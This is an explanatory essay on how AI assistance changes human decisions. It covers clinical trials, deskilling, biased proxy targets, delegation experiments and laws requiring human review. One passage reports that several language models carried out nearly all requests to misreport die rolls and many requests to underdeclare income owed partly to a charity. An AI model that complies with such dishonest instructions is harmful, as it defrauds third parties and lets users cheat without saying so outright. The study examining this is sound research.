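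That 75% is the average score for the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI. Their scores then rose by seven points, but a second look at each case might have raised them even without the AI. The transcripts also suggest that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's second opinion, although the AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering them. A doctor might therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it was partly repeating her own mistake.

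Doctors also have to decide what to do after a diagnosis, and several answers may be reasonable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 doctors on questions such as how to follow up a lung nodule found by chance. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher after statistical adjustment and took about two minutes longer per case. The graders did not deduct points for wrong suggestions, so longer answers may have had an advantage.

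| Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 available | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, redesigned procedure | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Management decisions, GPT-4 available | 36% | 43% | 44% |

(Everett and colleagues give the AI's own score as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results. The first row shows medians and the others averages.)

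In the second and third trials, doctors did better with AI than without it, but doctors with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of the three. All three trials used versions of GPT-4, and much stronger models are now available. A stronger model would probably score higher on its own, but Goh's first trial suggests that doctors using it might not improve as much.

This problem is harder for members of the public, who may not know which symptoms to mention. Bean and colleagues gave people written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. The models usually identified a relevant condition when given the full scenario, but people using them did no better than people using other sources. The study is only a rough guide to what happens at home, because a patient with real symptoms may describe them more fully than someone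 reading a scenario, or may leave out something embarrassing.

### Fewer errors, but healthier patients?

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda previously used decision trees that gave reminders for some common conditions, but these couldn't cover the variety of problems its clinicians saw.

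The first study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. OpenAI, which makes the model and took part in the research, reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and that managers had to coach them and track the warnings they ignored. The median visit lasted about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without, so longer visits may explain some of the benefit. Patients' reports of how they were doing did not clearly differ between the groups.

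A later randomised trial measured patients' health. According to ReachMD, the trial assigned 52 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, to use AI Consult 2.0, and 51 to work without it. The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, according to epocrates. Six Kenyan family doctors judged from the notes that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. However, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

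WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, also not statistically significant. That doesn't match the two percentages, though a statistical adjustment might explain the discrepancy. The trial was too small to show whether the tool affects treatment failures. If the groups were about the same size, the percentages amount to roughly 107 failures with the tool and 97 without, and chance alone would often produce a gap of ten. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

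The trial's outcome measure may also have missed the benefit. WEMU describes a baby whom Vyonne Njeri, one of Penda's clinical officers, thought had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Finding such a problem could matter enormously to the child without affecting whether his cold cleared up within two weeks.

However, care may have improved less than the graders' scores did. The tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and the graders worked from those notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now wrote down the answer would appear to be giving better care.

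An organisation deciding whether to adopt the tool can more easily accept weak evidence of benefit because it costs only 4 cents per patient, although longer visits would cost far more. Both studies used GPT-4o. A newer model might catch more errors, but a trial of this size would probably still be too small to show whether patients were healthier as a result.

### Does using AI weaken a doctor's own skill?

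In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which AI that points out possible growths raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed bowel cancer.

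Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had got used to such a system performed without it. Their detection rate in examinations without AI was 28.4% before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. If the drop reflects lost skill, the loss is large, because the doctors would now find nothing in about a fifth of the examinations in which they would previously have found something.

But the study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to become accustomed to AI. The patients might have been different in the second period. Detection rates without AI were 20.3% in one of the randomised trials and 40.4% in the other, so they vary a great deal with the patients and who examines them. Doctors might also have saved the AI for patients at higher risk, or had less time for each examination as the clinics got busier.

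A rough calculation suggests that the mix of patients would have had to change a lot to explain the drop by itself. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. To lower the overall rate from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill, the share of older patients would have to fall from about 54% to 30%. The 40% and 15% are invented, but a change that large should be visible in a clinic's records. A smaller change in the mix combined with a busier schedule would be harder to rule out.

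Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, since the operators Bainbridge described also needed practice to stay competent. Losing skill matters most where the system is sometimes unavailable or where a doctor has to notice what it misses. The evidence so far justifies checking doctors' unassisted performance from time to time, but it doesn't support a confident estimate of how much skill they lose.

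### What an average can hide

Randomised trials could measure loss of skill, but most aren't designed to. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use a system. It proposes comparing people with different histories of using the system at the same point in time. The percentages here are invented.

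| Doctor's history | Chance that today's decision is right |
|---|---|
| Has never had the system | 70% |
| Has it today for the first time | 80% |
| Has had it all along | 74% |
| Had it until today, when it was unavailable | 65% |

Having the system for the first time adds 10 points, which Wang and Baiocchi call the *immediate effect*. Having used it before reduces that gain by 6 points (the *habituation effect*), perhaps because the doctor now accepts its answers too readily or has started to ignore it. The sum is the *global effect*, a 4-point difference between always having the system and never having it. The doctor who loses the system does 5 points worse than one who never had it, which is a negative *skilling effect*.

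Many trials report one average for all their cases, which can hide changes over time. Suppose a system improves doctors' accuracy by 10 points in the first month and 4 in the second, then lowers it by 2 in the third. The average gain is 4 points. A system with the same monthly results in reverse order has the same average, but only the hospital using this second system has a good reason to continue. That hospital might also train its doctors on practice cases first, to avoid the early losses.

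Randomizing cases instead of doctors can cause a further error, because the same doctor then works both with and without the system. Suppose each doctor in the example has the system for half of her cases, and this produces half the habituation and half the loss of skill. She would be right 77% of the time with the system and 67.5% without it. The trial would show a gain of 9.5 points, more than twice the true effect of always having the system, partly because the system had made her unassisted work worse.

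The Dane County bail trial had this design, as one judge handled cases both with and without the printout. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later decisions and found no sign that they did, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

MASAI has a similar weakness. The trial randomised women, and the same radiologists read scans in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, the trial would have overstated the AI's benefit. There is no obvious sign of this, as they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, about the screening programme's rate before the trial, but a small decline would be hard to see in these figures. Penda's randomised trial avoided the problem by randomising clinicians, but an average over the whole trial could still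 hide changes in how they used the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to give some doctors the system throughout, give others no access, and have the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. On any given day, researchers can compare doctors who have just started with those who have used it all along, and doctors who have just lost it with those who never had it. Fewer doctors contribute to each comparison, however, so researchers running a small trial may do better to measure only the global effect. The method also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, which is a problem for language models that companies update every few months.

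Wang and Baiocchi tested their design with mathematics and simulations, so they offer no new evidence about how doctors change. But a group of hospitals introducing AI for colonoscopy could use the design to test what Budzyń and colleagues suspected. The hospitals would need to randomly choose when each doctor starts and stops using the AI, keep some doctors without it throughout, and compare how many adenomas the two groups find when neither is using it.

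## What changes when people act through an algorithm?

A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still examines one patient at a time, but whoever decided what the AI should mark as suspicious affects every patient examined with it, without meeting any of them. A mistake in that decision recurs in case after case. It can also be easier to correct than a doctor's habit, since one change to the system alters all later cases.

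### The judgements that go into a system

Meyer describes building a system as a series of human decisions. The table follows his steps, with invented examples for a bail score.

| Step | What someone has to judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find data | Which records are accurate, complete and recent enough | Court records alone, or police records too |
| Select and clean the data | Which periods, places and unusual cases to leave out | Whether to drop the months when covid closed the courts |
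| Choose a method | Which algorithm to use, and with what settings | A checklist of points, or many small branching rules |
| Present the result | What to make prominent | "30% chance of missing court", or "high risk" |
| Use the result | Whether it triggers an action or informs a person | Automatic release, or a phone call to a judge |
| Keep checking | When the world has changed too much for the old model | Whether to refit the score after the court starts sending reminders |

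Meyer's example for the last step is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's Google searches. Its estimates were quite good at first but later became much too high.

Analysts often make these choices without recording them or checking how much each one matters. Meyer also worries that they may keep adjusting an analysis until it gives the answer they expected. Even careful analysts can find it hard to predict a choice's effects. For instance, Meyer cites research in which including race in a model for university admissions could make admissions both fairer and more efficient, even though leaving it out sounds fair.

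A study by Silberzahn and colleagues suggests that such choices can change a study's results. They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. As Meyer recounts, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables. About two thirds found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and about a third did not. In a similar study of brain scans, 70 groups each analysed the same dataset in a different way and reached very different results.

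The football teams may have disagreed less than this suggests, because two teams can get nearly the same estimate even when only one of them finds a statistically significant result. The football teams also had no correct answer to check against, whereas people who build a predictive system can test it on new cases and discard the versions that do badly.

But testing doesn't remove the problem. The two admissions models in Lee and colleagues' experiment performed about equally well in testing but gave different results for most applicants. Accuracy tests also can't show whether the builders chose the right thing to predict.

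### When cost stands in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a case where the choice of what to predict did a lot of harm. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. To choose the patients, they use commercial algorithms, which by the industry's estimate score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm in this study predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

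The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar than white patients with the same score.

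The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, a year's care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have found little wrong.

Patients' costs did not reliably reflect how much care they needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than white patients' care. All the patients had insurance, but someone who can't get time off work or doesn't trust doctors may go without treatment, which keeps their bills low. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

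Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data in the same way, changing only what the models predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The patients the second model picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first, so the second model is less useful to anyone whose main aim is to save money.

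The paper's best-known estimate is larger, with the Black share of the automatically identified group rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the disparity were removed. This comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which no algorithm would know in advance. The estimate therefore measures the size of the gap, and the change from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

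Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have conditions that nobody has diagnosed. The sickest patients, like the defendants at highest risk, may also not be the ones who would benefit most from extra help. Predicting cost seemed reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money and most of the industry also predicted cost. A well-meaning team could easily have chosen it because the figures were already in the insurance records.

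### How far one choice reaches

Doctors could also influence who joined the hospital's programme, because they received a prompt to consider any patient above the 55th percentile. The table compares the patients who joined with those selected in simulations that filled the same number of places in other ways.

| How the places were filled | Black share |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
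| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores, at the same rates | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the doctors' effect, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance. Whoever chose the target influenced the programme's racial make-up far more than the doctors who reviewed the results.

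The staff who use an algorithm may undo what it was chosen to achieve. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service where a *strategic decision-maker* picks an algorithm to serve some social goal and caseworkers make the final decisions. If the caseworkers can change any recommendation, she has no control over the result. The paper proves that even if they can change only a small share, she may pick the wrong algorithm by ignoring what they will do.

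Suppose she has 100 training places and wants as many as possible to go to the long-term unemployed. Algorithm A recommends giving them 60 places, and algorithm B recommends 55. Caseworkers may change up to 10 recommendations. They think A gives too few places to promising younger applicants, so they give those applicants 10 of the 60 places, leaving 50 for the long-term unemployed. They leave B's list unchanged. She should therefore choose B, even though A recommends more places for the long-term unemployed.

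The paper suggests that she could choose the algorithm that does best if the caseworkers respond in the worst possible way. This approach seems too pessimistic for most offices, where staff share at least some of her goals. Asking the caseworkers what they think of each list would probably be more useful.

### Asking a machine to cheat

People who delegate their own tasks both set the goal and receive the benefit. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such delegation makes people less honest. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned 1 cent for each point reported, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

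In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report them. Those using the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
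| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated with each kind of instruction, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study. The vaguer instructions therefore don't seem to have especially attracted people who wanted to cheat.

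The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Someone who moved it one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat, just like someone who stopped one notch short of full profit. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported rolls, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held. The ranking of the four groups is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

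Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out anything dishonest, even to themselves. A person can ask a program for profit without telling it to lie, even when lying is how it will make that profit. As a commercial example, they cite a review-writing tool that regulators penalised for turning users' vague guidance into specific false claims.

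### Who refuses to carry it out?

People can also instruct a language model in ordinary words, as they would another person. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions telling both a human agent and a machine agent how to report the rolls. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, much as in the group that wrote rules. There was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to.

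Human and AI agents both usually obeyed requests to be honest, but they responded very differently to requests to cheat. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of such requests across this task and a later one about tax, even though they could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the instructor wanted. The difference remained when people and GPT-4 received instructions written for the other kind of agent.

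Machines' greater compliance affects the total amount of cheating more than any change in what people ask for. Of the 390 instructions written for a machine, 55 asked for full cheating. At the rates above, human agents would have carried out between 14 and 22 of these, and machines complying about 95% of the time would have carried out about 52.

The tax task had a more obvious victim, the Red Cross. People earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the charity. On average, participants wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically clear difference. The language models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. They may have been more cautious than in the die task because tax evasion is a familiar wrong, whereas misreporting a die roll could seem like part of a game.

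The researchers then tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. A company could add such a ban automatically, but it would need to foresee each kind of cheating. Nobody can do that, which is why a general warning would be useful.

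These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not predict those of newer models well. Newer models won't necessarily refuse more often, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings.

### Programming a machine to cooperate

Other experiments have found that people behave better when they act through a machine. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) studied choices in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's. In the first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each player in this game does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone is selfish.

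In an invented example, each of four players can give up 2 points so that all four, including herself, gain 1 each. A player who cooperates loses 1 point overall, but the group as a whole gains 2. People who programmed a self-driving car to make such choices cooperated more than people who made the choices directly.

In the U.S. Army article *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch said the team had expected the opposite, partly because of earlier research on people who act through human intermediaries. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes one such experiment, by Hamman and colleagues. When people could choose an agent to share out money for them, they tended to pick whoever gave away the least, and donations fell. Köbis and colleagues similarly found in a supplementary study that people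 preferred agents with a record of dishonest reports and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

De Melo's team thinks people cooperated more because programming makes selfish short-term rewards less prominent. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the second experiment supported this explanation. In the third, people still cooperated more when they could reprogram the car during the game, so the effect didn't depend on being held to an early decision. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs to how the other players behaved, which suggests that they hadn't stopped paying attention to their own results.

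*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, by a different team, also reports more cooperation when people program a vehicle in advance, and suggests that deciding early gives them a chance to think more broadly.

### Distance, vagueness and deciding ahead

Acting through a machine could change behaviour in at least three ways. The person is further from the act, she may be able to give a vague instruction, and she decides before the situation arises. The table shows which of these differ in each comparison.

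| Comparison | Distance | Vagueness | Deciding ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rolls oneself, or writing rules | Differs | Same | Differs | Honesty fell from 95% to about 75% |
| Writing rules, or setting a goal | Same | Differs | Same | Honesty fell from about 75% to about 15% |
| Playing directly, or programming a car | Differs | Probably similar | Differs | Cooperation rose |

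Vagueness is the best isolated of the three, because people who wrote rules and people who set a goal both acted through a program and in advance. But the controls they used also differed in other ways. A dial with "maximize profit" at one end may suggest that profit is an acceptable aim, though the result held when the researchers changed the labels.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of distance from the effect of deciding in advance. Both changed together in each set of experiments, yet behaviour got worse in the die task and better in the car experiments. So neither distance nor deciding in advance can be good or bad for behaviour in general, unless one of them was much stronger in one of the tasks.

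One possible explanation is that people who decide ahead think more about the total result. In the die task, always reporting a six gives the highest total. In a repeated dilemma, a player who looks beyond the next round may see that everyone, including herself, will do better if the group cooperates. This would explain both findings without any change in people's morals, but neither experiment tested it.

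A better test would use one task and vary three factors separately: whether people act themselves or through a program, whether they decide round by round or in advance, and whether they choose exact actions or a general aim. Testing every combination would take eight groups, and the researchers could run the test once with dice and once with a dilemma.

### Do differences between users survive?

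The die task suggests that differences in skill and temperament may persist when people send a language model to buy a car or negotiate rent, even if everyone uses the same model. The model reported honestly or dishonestly as instructed, so it largely preserved the difference between users. Human agents narrowed the difference because many of them refused to cheat.

Bargaining is more complicated because the result also depends on the other side. Suppose two people are selling identical bicycles through the same model. One writes, "Start at $220 and don't go below $180." The other writes, "Get me a fair price." The model has to choose the second seller's starting price and minimum, so her result depends heavily on its defaults. If most users write like her, their results may be very similar, but users who know what to ask for could still do better or worse.

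To measure whether users' differences persist when a model bargains for them, researchers could give many people's instructions to one model and have it bargain with the same opponent several times for each person. The differences persist if results vary much more between people than between repeated attempts for the same person. Researchers could then check whether the people who get better deals through the model also bargain well themselves or are only good at writing instructions.

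## Does a rule that a human must make the final decision work?

People who act through a system usually don't meet the people it affects. Many laws therefore require a person to make the final decision, or at least to check it. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Whether this review protects anyone depends on what the reviewer can notice and change.

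### What the rules require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

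If a human signature were enough to keep a decision from being "solely" automated, a bank could avoid the rule by employing someone like Meyer's loan officer, who knows only the applicants' scores. EU data protection authorities therefore say in their guidance that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

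Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't require a person to make the final decision. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. These duties were due to apply to such uses from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

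California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. An employer can't use a result that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) adds that the employer must tell the worker about the system's role. The article also reports that a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring and promotion as well.

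The duty to corroborate is more demanding than a duty to approve, because the reviewer has to look at something besides the score. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", just as the SCHUFA judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. How often a manager agrees with the system doesn't show whether she primarily relies on it, since she can reach the same conclusion on her own.

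### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. If they can't, requiring a person's approval makes a bad algorithm easier to defend without fixing it. The agency can reassure the public that a person always has the last word, and when something goes wrong, both the agency and the company that sold the system can blame that person.

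Green's objection has an empirical part, about what overseers can do, and a political part, about what agencies would do without them. If an agency would adopt the same algorithm with or without an overseer, even a weak overseer is worth having, as long as she corrects more harm than she causes and her time isn't better spent elsewhere. The objection is strongest where the agency could not have justified the algorithm without promising that someone would check it.

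### What overseers miss

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people use an algorithm's estimates and whether they correct its errors, in an experiment with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Participants did the task from Dietvorst's experiments, estimating American pupils' maths-test results from nine facts about each pupil. They could choose estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the estimate they chose unchanged, while others could adjust it as much as they liked.

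Participants who could adjust the model's estimates chose the model 73% of the time, compared with 66% for those who could not. They were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41). But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change estimates that were far from the truth than estimates that were close, and tended to change the bad ones by less.

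This fits Green's worry fairly well, since the chance to intervene made the algorithm more popular but didn't improve the results. But the study isn't a fair test of every overseer, because the participants had only the same facts as the model. A model working from a profile does worst on pupils who are unlike others with that profile, and someone who sees only the profile is unlikely to spot them. A teacher who knew the pupils might have done much better. Sele and Chugunova say the trade-off probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the monitor is, and whether the monitor can examine the inputs.

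In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

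About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest used a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

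The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair AI in favour of their own preferences.

These overseers had been warned about the bias and followed the system anyway. This is the most troubling detail, because Article 14 relies partly on overseers knowing a system's limits. Their pay may have been one reason, since they earned more for picking better performers, regardless of fairness. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre,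 concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

It also matters when the reviewer sees the algorithm's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming a judgement of their own. A reviewer who must corroborate a recommendation to fire someone will normally have read that recommendation first. The California law would probably protect workers better if it required the reviewer to record a view of the evidence before seeing the recommendation.

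### Is a person owed a hearing?

Child-protection workers have caught some mistaken scores, and a minority of bail judges improve on the algorithm, so the claim that "people are unable to oversee algorithms" is too broad. These professionals had facts that the score left out. A legislature could reasonably require human review where the reviewer has such facts and evidence shows that she uses them well.

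Another reply to Green is that someone who is about to lose her job may be entitled to explain herself to a person who can understand her reasons, even if the conversation doesn't reduce her employer's mistakes. She may have a good excuse that no database contains, or may want to argue that the rule itself is unfair. On this view, the hearing treats her as someone who can give and receive reasons. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI also connect human oversight with human autonomy.

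This is a serious argument, but it supports a right to be heard, which requires more than a human signature. Someone must listen, be able to explain the decision and have the power to change it. A manager who approves a dismissal in thirty seconds, without speaking to the worker, hasn't given her a hearing. The GDPR's right to express a view and contest a decision comes closer to this standard than its ban on "solely" automated decisions does. People may still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a hearing, especially if a mistake harms someone else, as when a court releases a dangerous defendant.

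### The moral crumple zone

In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but accounts that concentrate on those mistakes leave out how automation had given them little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

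A reviewer at a desk can be in a similar position if she has formal authority over every case but also a quota to meet and no independent evidence. How much she is blamed may also depend on whether she agreed with the system. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed it less harshly than one who rejected it. If the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting it gave the doctor no similar protection.

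Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. These jurors were members of the public reading short descriptions, and a real jury might decide differently. But the results suggest that a reviewer who worries about being sued has reason to agree with the system even when she thinks it is wrong.

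Making reviewers more liable for errors might encourage them to check more carefully. Xiao (2026) explores this with a mathematical model in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*. In the main example, a doctor is wrong 10% of the time when she quickly confirms an AI's diagnosis and 5% of the time when she works independently. Each error costs 2,000, so independent work saves an average of 100 per patient. But it takes extra effort, which the doctor values at 60, so she will work independently only if she bears more than 60% of the cost of errors.

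In this example, the company that runs the service does best by making the doctor bear 40% of the liability. She therefore confirms the AI's answers and pays for part of its mistakes. The company has chosen this moral crumple zone because it is cheap. The model is not evidence about real doctors, and it assumes that they do better without the AI. If the AI were more accurate, extra liability would give the doctor no reason to work independently.

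### Measuring the human share

How much of a decision is really the reviewer's? Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on information theory. For a system that gives a yes or no and a person who then decides, it is

human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the system's answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. A decision that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the person's decision that remains once we know the system's answer. Her share is 100% if her decision is unrelated to that answer, and 0% if the answer always predicts her decision.

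Suppose, using invented figures, that half of a doctor's patients are ill. In 40% of cases she sees strong evidence and would be right 95% of the time on her own. In the other 60%, her evidence is weak and she would be right 65% of the time. The system's errors are unrelated to hers, and in each case she follows her own judgment or the system's, whichever is more reliable.

| System's accuracy | Decisions against the system, per 1,000 | Human share | Final decisions that are right |
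|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 446 | 99% | 77% |
| 75% | 110 | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 56 | 31% | 92% |
| 97% | 0 | 0% | 97% |

In the second row, for example, the system's answer matches her decision 89% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.89 log₂ 0.89 − 0.11 log₂ 0.11 = 0.50, and dividing by 1 gives a share of 50%. In the last row, she formally decides every case but contributes nothing, and could still have to answer for 30 errors in every 1,000 decisions.

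Douer and Meyer's own example is a weapon system that needs an operator's approval. The operator's share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. It makes no difference in their model whether she has to approve each attack or can only veto it, because the same information leads her to the same choice. (A real operator with two seconds to use a veto might disagree.)

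The operator's share rises if she and the designers weigh the two kinds of error very differently. When the system is three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 10% to 40–50%. A person who no longer improves accuracy may therefore still have a substantial role, because she disagrees with the designers about how much each error matters. Whether that is welcome depends on whose values should govern the decision.

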